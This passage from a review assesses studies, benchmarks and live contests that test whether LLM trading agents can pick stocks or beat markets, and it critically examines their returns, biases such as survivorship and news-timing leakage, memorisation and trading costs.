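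The three periods were the crash and rebound of 2020, the falling market of 2022, and 2 January to 11 November 2026. Including 2022 is useful because KTD-Fin covered only one market, which rose. Wang ran six models with names and dates hidden, then repeated most of the runs with both shown, for a total of 91 runs. The models were small to mid-size, and none is among the strongest of late 2026.

The table shows average returns with names and dates hidden.

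| | 2020 | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +25.4% | +0.4% | +8.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +16.9% | −5.3% | +7.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +13.7% | −8.4% | +6.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +10.6% | −1.6% | −0.6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +7.4% | +1.4% | +2.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +0.9% | −3.7% | +7.8% |
| S&P 500 fund | +17.2% | −18.6% | +12.1% |
| All 56 stocks in equal amounts | +40.1% | −12.4% | +11.4% |
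| Simple trend-following rule | +67.4% | −5.9% | +19.0% |

All six models did much better than the index fund in 2022, mainly because they held so little stock. On average that year, they had only 44% of their money in shares. An investor with 44% in the index fund and the rest in cash would have lost about 8%. The models lost less than that on average, partly because they avoided growth stocks, which fell the most.

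Their timing in 2020 was poor. When the market peaked on 19 February, stocks made up 69% of their portfolios. They had cut that share to 14% by the time prices hit bottom on 23 March, and had raised it to just 42% by 30 June, when the rebound was mostly over. The trend-following rule, which involves no judgment about companies, made far more money than any agent that year.

Wang split each run's return much as Zhu and colleagues did, but with four factors: the market, company size, growth and momentum. In the median run, exposure to these factors accounted for 78% of the return. No run had a statistically significant alpha, and the largest t-statistic was 1.79.

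That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the typical standard error of a run's alpha was 7.2% a year. An agent would have needed an alpha of about 14% a year to pass the usual threshold for statistical significance, which hardly any human fund manager could do in a single year.

The average over all 91 runs is more informative: −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to +0.1%. The true interval is probably somewhat wider, because all the models traded the same three markets and so shared the same luck. Even so, the average is no evidence of skill at picking stocks.

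### Comparison with random choices

A run has only one return but contains many separate decisions. Wang scored all 9,101 purchases and sales against random ones. For example, if an agent bought shares in a chip company one day, the program replaced that company with another technology company chosen at random from the list and calculated what the purchase would have earned. It did this 1,000 times for every decision.

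An agent without skill should land at the 50th percentile of these random versions on average, and the runs averaged the 54th. If the 91 runs were independent, chance alone would typically move that average by about 3 points in either direction, so the difference could easily be luck. Wang also replaced every holding in each portfolio with a random stock from the same sector, and on that test the agents averaged the 48th percentile.

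These comparisons also avoid a serious flaw in the list of stocks. Wang used the 56 largest companies of today, and nobody in early 2020 could have known which companies those would be. This survivorship bias had a large effect. Holding all 56 stocks in equal amounts returned 40.1% in 2020, more than twice the index fund's return. An agent picking at random from such a list would tend to beat the index, but not other random picks from the list.

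The same flaw affects Wang's conclusion that the agents tended to sell too early. The stocks they sold beat the index by 0.32% over the next five days. But over 20 days, the stocks they bought and those they sold both beat the index by about 1%, or roughly 0.25% every five days. Most of the 0.32% therefore probably reflects the list and has little to do with when the agents sold.

Chance also had a large effect on the ranking of the models, so their order in the table means little. Two runs of the same model in the same period that differed only in their seeds ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, and in 2026 only 8.7 points separated the best model from the worst. Three of the six models had just one seed per period.

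### What the headlines added

Five of the six models traded often enough to show a pattern, and all five favored stocks with high news scores, especially those of companies that had reported good results or raised their forecasts. But a stock's news score had almost no relation to its return over the following five days. The rank correlation was 0.004, where 1 would mean that stocks with higher scores always did better and 0 would mean no relation.

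To measure the effect of the headlines, Wang ran GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash again without news. In another set of runs, Wang assigned each company's headlines to a different company, so the agents read the usual kind of news about the wrong company. Each experiment had 18 runs, which Wang compared with normal runs of the same model, period and seed.

| Change to the news | Change in total return (95% interval) | Change in five-day result per decision |
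|---|---|---|
| No headlines | −0.3 points (−3.4 to +2.7) | +0.09 points |
| Another company's headlines | −2.2 points (−5.3 to +1.1) | +0.15 points |

Wang concludes that the agents earned as much without their headlines. The results fit that conclusion but don't rule out a modest benefit from the news, since returns were 2.2 points lower with the wrong headlines and the interval is wide. Individual decisions, by contrast, were slightly better without the correct news, but the differences could easily be chance.

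Seeing bad headlines made almost no difference to what the agents sold. They sold 31.4% of the holdings that had recently had a bad headline, and 31.2% of such holdings when Wang hid the headlines. They were presumably reacting to the fall in price that came with the news.

The five models favored companies with good results and raised forecasts, the kind of news that moves prices most, so this result doesn't show that LLMs can't understand news. Their problem was that these companies are among the most closely watched in the world, and their prices already reflected the news by the next morning's opening.

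### How the timing of news can create false profits

Many earlier backtests found that news predicts returns, but some of their profits probably came from an error in matching headlines to prices. US exchanges normally close at 16:00 New York time, and companies often publish their results shortly afterwards. Suppose a stock closes at $100, the company reports excellent results at 16:05, and the stock opens the next morning at $104. A backtest that matches news to prices by calendar date puts the headline next to the $100 close. If it also fills orders at that close, it buys at $100 on news published five minutes later and records a 4% gain. A trader who bought at the next opening would have paid $104 and gained nothing.

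Wang measured the effect with a simple rule on the 2026 data. The rule buys a stock for one day after a headline reports better-than-expected results or a raised forecast, and sells it short after a headline reports disappointing results or a lowered forecast.

| How the backtest handles news | Trades | Average result per trade |
|---|---|---|
| Matched by date, trading from close to close | 444 | +32.0 basis points |
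| Matched by minute of publication, trading from the next open | 458 | −6.7 basis points |

On a $10,000 trade, that is the difference between gaining $32 and losing $6.70. The false profit came from 178 headlines that appeared after the close and earned 103 basis points each when matched by date. If each of these led to one trade, the remaining trades lost about 15 basis points each even in the flawed version.

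A real strategy that made 32 basis points a day would be extremely profitable, so this error alone could make a useless system look excellent. Wang also sorted the headlines from all three periods into 22 groups, based on 11 types of news and whether the news was good or bad for the company. Five of the groups seemed to predict the next day's return when news was matched by date, but none did with correct timing.

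The harm comes mainly from the price at which the backtest fills orders. When Wang let agents read the evening's headlines before deciding but still filled their orders at the next open, the agents earned no more than before. They had information they should not have had, but the opening price already reflected it.

Such errors are easy to miss. Wang's software checks for leaks by replacing everything after a chosen day with random data and looking for changes in what the agent saw up to that day. Wang planted several leaks, including matching by date. The check missed the date-matching leak in all four of the 2026 runs where Wang tried it, because it looked at three fixed days and the agents made no decisions on any of them. It caught all 48 planted leaks once Wang moved it to days when the agents traded.

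An agent that acted within minutes might still profit from news. For the 56 stocks in 2026, news about results and forecasts moved the price 0.88% in the expected direction, relative to the index, by the next day's close. About 0.54 points of that came within roughly the first hour. A trader who waited until after that hour would have kept 0.24% after costs, but the t-statistic was only 1.2. Wang describes the remaining gain as too small to measure. It may be a real gain that can't be confirmed with one year of data.

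### Why memory didn't help

Some of the models had memorized a good deal about stock moves in 2022. Wang gave GPT-5.6 Luna no data and asked it how individual stocks had moved over 20-day periods that year. Its answers had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves and got the direction right 75% of the time. For periods after its training cutoff, the correlation was 0.25, with an interval that included zero. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had also memorized 2022 fairly well, but the small Llama model had memorized nothing useful.

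Despite that memory, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 9.7% on average over six runs in 2022 when it could see the companies' names and the dates, compared with 3.7% when both were hidden. It held more stock when it could see the names, which cost it money in a falling market. The other models mostly did the same. Showing the names raised the agents' exposure to the market in 38 of 43 pairs of runs, with no sign of better stock picking.

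Wang tested this more directly by asking GPT-5.6 Luna to forecast 20-day moves from the same data with and without names. The names didn't improve its forecasts. The model evidently had the knowledge but didn't use it for this task. Perhaps it can recall what happened when asked about one stock in one month, but not when given a long table of 56 stocks. The instructions also described the task as a simulation in which the agent had only the information available at the time, which may have made recall less likely.

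This supports the earlier finding from KTD-Fin that real names made little difference to returns. Memory might still affect returns with another prompt or a more capable model. Wang cites *Profit Mirage* (2025), which describes trading systems whose backtested returns disappear once the test moves past the model's training cutoff.

### Instructions and short selling

The KTD-Fin agents were not told to look for good companies, so better instructions might have helped them. Wang tried several additions to the prompt on a shorter list of nine stocks and index funds. A rule to keep at least 30% in cash when the market looked uncertain or dangerous lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's share in stocks by 30.3 percentage points, with a drop in all six comparisons. The model followed instructions well, but none of the rules improved its choice of stocks.

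Wang also let three models sell short, which the KTD-Fin agents couldn't do. The stocks they shorted in 2022 trailed the index by 1.1% over the next five days. The stocks they shorted after the 2020 crash then beat the index by 2.2%. Short selling helped when the market kept falling and hurt when it recovered, so it mostly changed the agents' exposure to the market's direction.

### StockBench

Wang's agents had headlines but no company figures. The agents in *STOCKBENCH* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) had some of both. This benchmark also comes from Tsinghua University, but from a different group than KTD-Fin. To avoid the memory problem, the researchers tested the agents on the period from 3 March to 30 June 2025, after the training cutoffs of the main models at the time.

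Each agent started with $100,000 in cash and could buy shares in 20 large companies from the Dow Jones index. Every morning it reviewed all 20, with up to five recent news articles on each. It then chose some to study more closely and received figures on them such as market value, dividend, and share price relative to earnings. The KTD-Fin agents did not have the price-to-earnings figure.

The researchers ran 13 models three times each and compared their average returns with those of an investor who bought equal amounts of all 20 stocks on the first day and held them. That investor made 0.4%, and eight of the 13 models did better. The best, Qwen3-235B-Think, made 2.5%, and the worst lost 2.8%. The abstract says that most models struggle to beat this baseline, but the results section says that most of them beat it, and the published figures support the results section.

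This is still not much evidence that the models can pick stocks. The largest lead was 2.1 percentage points over 82 trading days, and all the models traded the same stocks in the same four months. Chen and colleagues don't separate the effect of market exposure from the effect of choosing particular companies.

Holding cash may explain part of the result. All 13 models had a smaller maximum fall than the baseline's 15.2%, with most falls between 13% and 15%. An investor with 10% in cash and the rest in the 20 stocks would have had a maximum fall of about 13.7%. The agents started entirely in cash, while the baseline was fully invested from the first day of a period that included a sharp market drop.

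The list of stocks available also mattered more than the choice of model. Kimi-K2 lost 4.6% with a list of 5 stocks, gained 3.2% with 10, gained 1.9% with 20, and lost 0.5% with 30. That range of almost 8 percentage points is wider than the gap between the best and worst of the 13 models. A researcher who picked the list after seeing the results could make the same model look good or bad.

### Two decades of prices

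Four months is too short to show how an agent copes with different markets. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used its own test framework, FINSABER, to test two published LLM trading systems, FinMem and FinAgent, on data from 2004 to 2024. Earlier evaluations of such systems were often very small. In their developers' own tests, FinMem traded five stocks over six months, and another system, TradingAgents, traded three stocks over three months.

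The researchers first repeated FinMem's original test, which covered October 2022 to April 2023. FinMem's developers had reported a 61.8% gain on Tesla shares, while holding them lost 20.5%. In the new runs, FinMem gained 19.9% on Tesla with one version of GPT-4o and 5.3% with another. Both results were far better than holding Tesla, but on Netflix and Microsoft both versions did worse than buying and holding the shares.

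For the longer test, Li and colleagues drew stocks from the S&P 500 as it stood at the start of each period, including companies that were later delisted. This removes the survivorship bias that affects Wang's list. They selected stocks in several ways, such as picking five at random or taking those with strong momentum. The LLM system then decided each day whether to buy, sell or hold each stock. The table gives average yearly returns, with Sharpe ratios in brackets.

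| How the stocks were chosen | Buy and hold | FinAgent | FinMem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five at random (91 companies over the whole test) | 6.7% (0.32) | 4.5% (0.09) | −0.1% (−0.25) |
| Strong momentum (84 companies) | 9.9% (0.38) | 14.0% (0.10) | 3.6% (0.03) |

FinAgent's Sharpe ratio on momentum stocks compares less well than its 14.0% average return. These figures are averages over many separate stocks and periods, so a few huge gains can raise the average return even when the typical result is poor. FinAgent's alpha on those stocks was 6.6% a year, with a p-value of 0.35, meaning luck alone would produce a result at least this far from zero about a third of the time. None of the other reported alphas was significant either.

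The two systems also did worse than buying and holding in years when the S&P 500 rose or fell by at least 20%. In the rising years, buying and holding had an average Sharpe ratio of 0.61, compared with 0.12 for FinAgent and −0.19 for FinMem. The weakness in falling years may be specific to these two systems, since Wang's agents held plenty of cash in 2022.

The models' training data probably covered much of the period, and the researchers didn't hide the companies' names. The researchers argue that any memorization would have helped the LLMs, which makes the poor results more convincing. That is mostly right, although Wang's results show that a model can memorize a period without profiting from it.

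In FINSABER, the systems decided when to own a given stock, while another method chose which stocks to consider, so the study is only indirectly about stock picking. It is good evidence that two well-known systems, using models from the GPT-4o generation, couldn't time their trades. It tells us little about whether a newer model could compare 300 companies and find the best ones.

A long history is also more likely to mislead when the result is good. In July 2026, JPMorgan strategists reported that their best AI agent had beaten a portfolio of 60% stocks and 40% bonds by 0.7 percentage points a year over 20 simulated years, according to 李 in *AI基金经理更厉害？*. The agent moved money between stocks and bonds and didn't choose companies. If it ran on an LLM, its training data may well have covered the crashes of 2008 and 2020. The bank warned against taking the result as proof that AI can keep beating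 the market.

### Studies in which text did predict returns

There is better evidence that LLMs can extract useful signals from text when a fixed rule does the trading. In *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?* (*Journal of Financial Economics*, 2026), Lopez-Lira and Tang, who also worked on the study of memorised economic data, had GPT models score headlines that appeared after the models' training cutoffs, so the models couldn't have memorised the outcome. According to Wang's summary, the scores predicted how prices drifted after the news, especially for small companies.

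This doesn't contradict Wang's findings. Wang tested only very large companies, and the prices of small ones take longer to absorb news because fewer investors follow them. Researchers also knew long before LLMs existed that prices can keep drifting for weeks after a company reports its results. Wang found slight evidence of this drift, with stocks beating the index by 0.34% in the five days after good results. But across 22 groups of headlines, one or two such findings would be expected by chance.

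Even for large companies, an LLM's scores of news tone slightly predicted returns. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna to score the tone of each day's headlines and compared the scores with the next day's returns, measured from the next open. The rank correlation was 0.021, with a t-statistic of 2.5. The correlation for a score based on a word list was only 0.005, so the LLM's scores seem to contain information that word counts miss.

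Trading costs would wipe out this advantage. A strategy that held the stocks with the highest scores would have to replace 82% of them every day, and a cost of 2.7 basis points on each purchase and sale would cancel the gain. The cost is at least 5 basis points in Wang's benchmark and averages 10 in KTD-Fin. A large fund with very low costs might benefit somewhat from combining such a signal with others, but an agent trading on it alone would lose money.

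Company reports might offer a longer-lasting advantage than headlines, because they are long and fewer people read them closely. Wu (2026), in an undergraduate thesis at NYU Shanghai, used an LLM to rank Chinese companies' stocks based on their disclosures. These rankings had little in common with those based on conventional figures, which suggests that the text contained different information. From September 2022 to June 2025, portfolios that used both did clearly better than those that used conventional figures alone.

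The best combination only slightly beat the STAR 50, an index of technology-heavy companies listed in Shanghai, and others finished close to it. A small lead is also less impressive when it comes from the best of several combinations. The model may have known how some of these companies fared, depending on its training cutoff. Wu concludes that an LLM's reading of disclosures works best as an addition to other methods.

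Another way to rule out memory is to train a model only on old text. Wang cites a study by Foley and colleagues (2026) that forecast stock returns using a language model trained on nothing written after 1995. Such a model can read news from any later year without hindsight. But it is much less capable than a current LLM, so its results can't show what the best models could do.

### A brokerage's test over 53 months

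The most favourable result for AI stock picking in China comes from a brokerage. 中财网's *AI多Agent协同选股实验* (2026), a short report on a financial news site, describes the test, which ran from January 2022 to May 2026. It used the lists of favourite stocks that Chinese brokerages publish every month, and compared four AI selection methods with the Wind All-A index, which covers the whole A-share market. It mainly tested whether several AI agents working together could imitate a brokerage's investment committee. The brokerage concluded that they could, and that they steadily beat the market over the long run.

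The 53-month replay is almost twice as long as KTD-Fin's, but the models may still remember the period from their training data. The 中财网 report doesn't mention any attempt to hide the names or dates.

The comparison with the whole market is also too favorable to the AI, because human analysts had already picked the stocks on the monthly lists and may deserve some of the credit. A fairer test would compare the AI's choices with a portfolio of equal investments in every stock on the lists, to see whether the AI added anything.

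All four methods relied on the same core traits: a low share price relative to earnings, money flowing into the stock, and few other investors crowding into it. Buying stocks with a low price relative to earnings is one of the oldest investment styles, so separating the return on that style from the return on the AI's choice of companies would take an attribution like KTD-Fin's. 中财网 also does not report how large the AI's lead was or whether it was measured after trading costs.

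The brokerage was more cautious in its own assessment than its headline result suggests. It found AI better at reproducing past statistical patterns than at judging economic policy or the prospects of whole industries, and it recommended that people review the AI's choices. This conclusion is plausible, but the brokerage employs analysts and so has an obvious reason to favor it.

### What replays can and cannot show

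Replays are most useful for comparing two versions of the same agent. Wang could run an agent through the same days with and without headlines, which is impossible in a live market because each day happens only once. Replays can also show clearly whether an instruction changes an agent's behaviour, as the cash rule did.

Measuring skill is much harder. At the standard error in Wang's runs, even an agent that really added 3% a year by choosing companies would need about 23 years of data to reach an expected t-statistic of 2. Scoring thousands of decisions separately gets more information from a short period, but decisions made on the same day in the same market aren't independent, so they add less than the same number of independent decisions would.

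Most of the common flaws in replays tend to raise the agent's returns, including the model's memory of the period, news that arrives too early and a list of companies already known to have succeeded. A failure is therefore usually more believable than a success, but it is evidence only about the kind of agent that failed. Wang tested modest models that answered one message a week about the most closely followed companies in America, and FINSABER tested two older systems. Neither tested a leading model that could read full company accounts, run its own calculations and look for opportunities among small companies.

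A replay also can't reproduce the competition a model would face today. Investors in 2020 didn't have LLMs that could read every headline within seconds. A 2026 model that found profitable news in the 2020 data would have an advantage over them, but today's investors trade differently and can use the same model.

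## Picks recorded before the outcome was known

The simplest way around these problems is to ask a model for its picks today and wait to see how they do. Researchers don't have to hide company names or dates in a forward test like this, because the outcome can't yet be in the model's training data or on the web. The model can therefore search the web and read a company's latest results before picking its stock, and it competes with investors who have similar tools.

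The main drawback of recording picks in advance is that it takes many years to rule out luck, and the longest records available run for about nine months.

Each day also happens only once, so nobody can repeat a live test to check a surprising result. *AlphaForgeBench* (2026), which tests how well LLMs design trading strategies, calls this a "reproducibility crisis". It warns that a single live run is unreliable because an LLM's trades vary so much between runs. The live benchmarks so far still mostly report one result per agent.

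### Recommendations to ordinary investors

In *AI Managed Household Portfolios*, an April 2026 working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan studied the advice a household investor would get from a chatbot. From 22 August 2025, they asked daily for portfolios that would beat a market index over the next year. From 23 September, they also had ChatGPT 5.0 manage an existing portfolio. The paper covers five models: ChatGPT 5.0 and 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast. In early checks, the wording and tone of the request did not affect the answers.

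The models recommended very few companies, mostly famous ones. ChatGPT 5.0 chose about 20 holdings and put 18% to 20% of the money in the chip maker Nvidia. Gemini's portfolios had a median of 4.5 stocks. Chip companies made up 40.9% of the portfolios on average. The average recommended company was worth about 15 times as much as the average company in the comparison sample, and its share price had usually been rising. ChatGPT's portfolio became more concentrated as the model managed it, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Chatbots chase headlines when picking stocks research finds* (2026).

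Carlin and colleagues conclude that media attention drives most of the recommendations. The average recommended company had appeared in 156,800 news articles, compared with 16,500 for the average company in the sample. But large and successful companies get more coverage, so it is hard to say how much the coverage itself matters. The models recommended some of the most closely followed companies in the market, where an advantage over other investors is hardest to find.

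To test for skill, the researchers compared each recommended stock with a group of companies that were similar in size, in share price relative to the accounting value of the business, and in return over the past year. The comparison serves the same purpose as the attribution in KTD-Fin, but it accounts for size and valuation, which KTD-Fin leaves out.

The recommended portfolios beat the S&P 500 by 1.75 points over six months, which was statistically significant. They beat similar companies by only 0.64 points, which could easily be luck. The abstract of *AI Managed Household Portfolios* reports no significant abnormal return for either the buy-and-hold or the actively managed portfolios.

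Even the lead over the S&P 500 was unimpressive for the risk involved. Unless told otherwise, the models chose stocks that react strongly to the market, with an average beta of 1.6. If the market rose 5% in six months, that beta alone would put a portfolio about 3 points ahead. In January 2026, the researchers began asking the models to keep the beta between 0.9 and 1.1, and the models stayed near the top of that range.

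The models may have had some skill, but the record is far too short to tell. Their lead of 0.64 percentage points in six months is about 1.3 points a year, which many fund managers would be glad to have, but it can't be distinguished from zero. The daily portfolios also provide less evidence than their number suggests. By April 2026, only those from about the first two months could have completed six months, and these six-month periods overlap so heavily that the figures describe little more than one stretch of the market.

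The actively managed portfolios also had to earn back their trading costs. ChatGPT 5.0 replaced 3.13% of its portfolio a day and Claude replaced 9.05%. At that rate, Claude would replace its whole portfolio about every 11 trading days, somewhat faster than Claude Opus 4.7 did during KTD-Fin's 27 months.

Carlin and colleagues stress that they studied "an untrained household investor, not a professional". A professional might ask about less familiar companies, supply better data or check the model's reasoning, so the results are a better guide to what chatbots recommend by default than to what a skilled user could get from them.

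### Daily ratings of a thousand stocks

The most favourable evidence comes from *Autonomous Market Intelligence* (2026), by Chen and Pu of Peking University. They had a leading US model rate almost every stock in the Russell 1000 (an index of about 1,000 large US companies) on each trading day from April 2025 to January 2026. They used the latest version of the model, which they don't name, and collected nearly 156,000 sets of ratings.

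After the market closed, Chen and Pu entered the same prompt for each stock into the model's ordinary web interface. The model searched for its own sources, including news sites and posts on X, and then rated the stock from −5 to +5 for periods ranging from one day to one year. Chen and Pu collected all the ratings before the market next opened, assumed purchases at that opening price and measured the return to the following trading day's opening. This avoids the timing error that created false profits in Wang's tests with news.

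A portfolio of the 20 stocks with the highest one-day ratings gained about 50%, compared with about 26% for the index. Chen and Pu adjusted for six factors: the market, company size, valuation, profitability, investment and momentum. They report an alpha of 0.184% a day, or about 46% a year, with a t-statistic of 2.46. For the 100 highest-rated stocks, the alpha fell to 0.118% a day. The lowest-rated stocks did not do worse than the factors would predict by a statistically significant amount.

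An alpha of 46% a year from famous companies would be extraordinary, and there are several reasons to think the true figure is much lower. The most important is that the regression seems to understate the portfolio's market exposure. It gives a beta of only about 0.3, which Chen and Pu interpret as a preference for defensive stocks. But the four companies with the highest average ratings were Broadcom, Nvidia, Microsoft and AppLovin, which are hardly defensive. The chatbots in the study by Carlin and colleagues also favoured large technology companies, and the stocks they chose had an average beta of 1.6.

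The low beta may come from a timing mismatch. The portfolio's returns run from one opening to the next, while the standard published factor returns run from close to close, and Chen and Pu don't mention correcting for this. If the market jumps overnight, the jump falls on one day in the portfolio's returns and on the next day in the market's, so the regression misses part of the connection between them.

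Any market return that the regression fails to capture is counted as alpha. The study's regressions imply that the market gained about 0.15% a day on average. If the portfolio's true beta was 1, about 0.1 percentage points of the 0.184% were market return. The remaining 0.08% would have a t-statistic of roughly 1, which could easily be luck. Comparing the portfolio directly with the index gives a similar result, since a lead of 24 percentage points over nine months is about 0.1% a day.

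The draft is also inconsistent about its main result. The text gives an alpha of 0.184% and a Sharpe ratio of 2.43, while the tables give 0.334% and 3.23. The smaller figures seem more likely to be correct, because the average daily return in the tables would compound to about 75% rather than 50%. If the larger figures are correct, the alpha would still be close to the usual threshold for statistical significance, even with a beta of 1.

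Most of the portfolio's money was probably in a handful of companies. Broadcom was among the 20 highest-rated stocks on about 63% of days and Nvidia on about 61%. Chen and Pu also weighted the stocks by market value, so a company worth $4 trillion received 100 times as much money as one worth $40 billion. As in KTD-Fin, a good nine months for AI chip makers could show up in the regression as skill at choosing companies, because the six factors don't cover industries.

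This could also explain why the model seemed able to find winners but not losers. Chen and Pu suggest that good news about a company is usually clear, while managers disguise bad news and social media adds noise. That is plausible, but the same pattern would appear if the model simply tended to pick large technology companies and those companies did well. The test began just after the sharp fall in US shares in spring 2025, so it mostly covers a recovery.

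Trading costs are a smaller problem but still matter. The list of 20 stocks changed by 57.4% a day on average, so more than half the portfolio could need replacing on an average day. Chen and Pu put the cost at 1.6 basis points per trade, which would reduce the alpha by about a tenth. The 5 basis points in Wang's benchmark would reduce it by nearly a third, and KTD-Fin's average of 10 would reduce it by more than half. These are upper estimates, because the largest holdings may have changed less often than the smaller ones.

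The ratings were fairly consistent. Chen and Pu asked about 30 of the stocks roughly 350 times each. They randomly split the answers for each stock and day into two halves, and the averages of the halves had a correlation of 0.94. The portfolio used single answers, which had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the average. If the ratings contain useful information, averaging several answers for each stock might improve the picks.

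The study is still better evidence than most backtests with high returns. The model couldn't have known the outcomes, the researchers covered a thousand companies, and nobody chose the news for it. Chen and Pu planned to keep collecting and publishing ratings. Another year of results, with factor returns measured from opening to opening, would show whether any of the alpha is real.

### Live trading benchmarks

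Several research groups have let LLM agents run simulated portfolios on live prices. Of these benchmarks, only *AI-Trader* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) includes Chinese A-shares. It gave six models the same tools for checking prices, searching the web, reading news, doing calculations and trading. The models could choose stocks from the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies on the US Nasdaq exchange, or the SSE 50, which covers 50 large companies in Shanghai. The stock tests ran from 1 October to 7 November 2025.

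| Model | US shares | A-shares |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2 | +9.56% | +1.31% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +8.39% | −1.23% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +3.11% | +0.84% |
| GPT-5 | +1.56% | −3.53% |
| Qwen3-Max | +0.39% | −3.86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.06% | −1.53% |
| Comparison | +1.87% (Nasdaq-100 fund) | +1.65% (SSE 50) |

Three of the six models beat the index fund in the US, and none beat the index in China. Fan and colleagues conclude that AI agents beat liquid markets like the US more easily than markets where government policy matters more. But the US test covered only 28 trading days, and the Chinese test covered even fewer because of the October holiday. MiniMax's US portfolio had a volatility of 25% a year, so its value would typically move up or down by about 8% over that period by chance. The agents also traded hourly in the US and daily in China, so the results from the two markets are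 hard to compare.

The records show how news affected the decisions of one agent, DeepSeek. On 10 October, it found reports that President Trump was threatening large tariffs on Chinese goods. It cut technology stocks from about 99% of its portfolio to 70%, bought shares in PepsiCo and an electricity company, and avoided much of the loss when the Nasdaq index fell by more than 3%. Two weeks later, it missed a rally in Shanghai because it had moved into banks and energy companies after reading a single optimistic article about a slow, steady rise in the market. Both decisions were mainly bets on types of stock, so they are weak evidence of whether DeepSeek can tell a good company from a bad one.

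Yu, Li and You (2025) tested more models for longer in *LiveTradeBench*. They gave 21 LLMs live prices and news for 15 large US stocks from 18 August to 24 October 2025. Each day, each model decided how to divide its money among the stocks and cash. All 21 made money, with returns from 1.78% to 6.25%. The results table doesn't include a market index, so it doesn't show how many models beat the market.

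Yu and colleagues tested whether the timing of the decisions mattered. For each model, they recalculated the returns as if it had held the portfolio it chose a few days earlier. If a model reacts well to news, its old decisions should do worse than its new ones. They conclude that delays harmed performance, but the effect in stocks was tiny, and a delay of two days slightly improved the average return. The harm was clearer in the betting markets they also tested. The stock results suggest that the models' daily changes to their portfolios added very little to returns.

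Qian, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *When Agents Trade*, ran another live benchmark, Agent Market Arena, from 1 August to 30 September 2025. They combined four agent designs with five LLMs, and each of the 20 resulting agents decided daily whether to buy, sell or hold Tesla, the drug company BioMarin, Bitcoin or Ethereum. Tesla's shares rose 46.88%, while the best agent gained 40.83% on them and several lost money. These results contradict the paper's conclusion that LLM agents consistently outperform buying and holding.

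Sixteen of the 20 agents did better than holding BioMarin, which fell 6.89%, but even an agent that never bought the stock would have done so. Five of the 16 used the same design, made up of many specialised agents, and each earned exactly 23.70% whichever LLM it used, so the LLM apparently made no difference to their trades. Because the benchmark includes only two companies, it tests the timing of purchases and sales much more than the choice of stocks.

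### Contests with real money

In Alpha Arena, the best-known public contest, the US start-up Nof1 gives each model $10,000 of real money. Six models traded cryptocurrencies for just over a fortnight in the first season, according to Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can't trade crypto*. When the season ended on 3 November 2025, Qwen3 Max had $12,231 and DeepSeek had $10,489, while the other four had lost between 42% and 59% of their money, according to the balances in ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*.

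Nof1 then moved to US technology stocks. The official contest ran from 20 November to 3 December 2025, according to *Emergent Behavior in Constrained and Unconstrained Financial Environments*, a student research project. Eight models competed in four competitions with different rules. In one, the models could see how their rivals were doing, and in another they could use high leverage, which means trading with borrowed money. With ten times leverage, a 5% fall in a stock wipes out half of the trader's own money.

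Only six of the 32 results were profitable, and the accounts together lost about a third of their money, according to a Bloomberg article republished by ThinkAdvisor (2026). Grok 4.20 had the best result, making 158 trades in the competition that showed the models their rivals' performance. Qwen made 1,418 trades under the same instructions. Poor stock picking alone can hardly explain such large losses in two weeks. Leverage and frequent trading probably caused much of the loss, so the contest is stronger evidence about how LLMs handle risk than about how well they choose companies.

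The Bloomberg article also describes how Jim Moran, who writes the blog Flat Circle, compared 11 AI trading contests. At least one model made money in every contest, but the median model made money in only two. The median is the better guide because the best of several models may just be lucky. Moran considers most of the contests too short and noisy to support firm conclusions. He also expects the same agents would do better inside a good hedge fund, where they would have private research and better trading terms.

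Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, agrees that LLMs can't yet make money on their own. He says they trade at the wrong moment, put the wrong amount into each position, and trade too often, and that they need sophisticated software and data around them. This is plausible, but Nof1's business is helping individual investors build AI trading agents with that kind of support, so he has a reason to emphasise that need.

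Public contests may also miss the most successful systems. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue Management, writes that none of the AI trading bots he follows has shown a lasting advantage. But he expects anyone who finds a profitable system to keep quiet about it, since trading on it pays better than attracting followers. Selective publication can also make AI systems look better than they are, because someone can run ten forward tests in private and publish only the one that went well.

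In May 2026, Nof1 was preparing a second full season in which the models could search the web, think for longer and use more data. These changes would make the contest a much better test of stock picking. No results from that season seem to be available yet. 新浪网's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), dated 27 November, still refers to only two seasons of the contest.

### A currency trial in Hong Kong

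In a more recent trial, researchers at the University of Hong Kong gave ten LLMs $100,000 each to trade currencies on live prices for six weeks, starting in April 2026. HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026) reports that Qwen gained 9.9% and DeepSeek lost 15.1%, while GPT and GLM came close to breaking even. DeepSeek, Claude and Gemini each made more than 1,000 trades, and DeepSeek and Gemini also used relatively high leverage.

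The trial is only indirectly relevant to stocks. A currency trader doesn't choose between companies, and spends most of the work judging interest rates, economic news and market trends. Currencies also have no general upward trend like the one that lifted most of the KTD-Fin portfolios, because one currency can only rise against another that falls. The Hong Kong agents could also trade precious metals and the S&P 500 index, so their results don't come purely from currencies.

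The lesson about overtrading seems to apply here too. The most active Hong Kong agents included some of the biggest losers, as in KTD-Fin and Alpha Arena. Six weeks is too short to rank the models reliably, and HKU Business School itself warns against treating the results as a measure of long-term investment ability.

### Newer models

Nobody appears to have published a forward test of stock picking with models released since mid-2026. The Hong Kong trial used GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were already available in the spring, and most of the stock tests used models from 2025. Some delay is unavoidable, since even a test that began the day Claude Fable 5.2 came out would have less than four weeks of results by early December.

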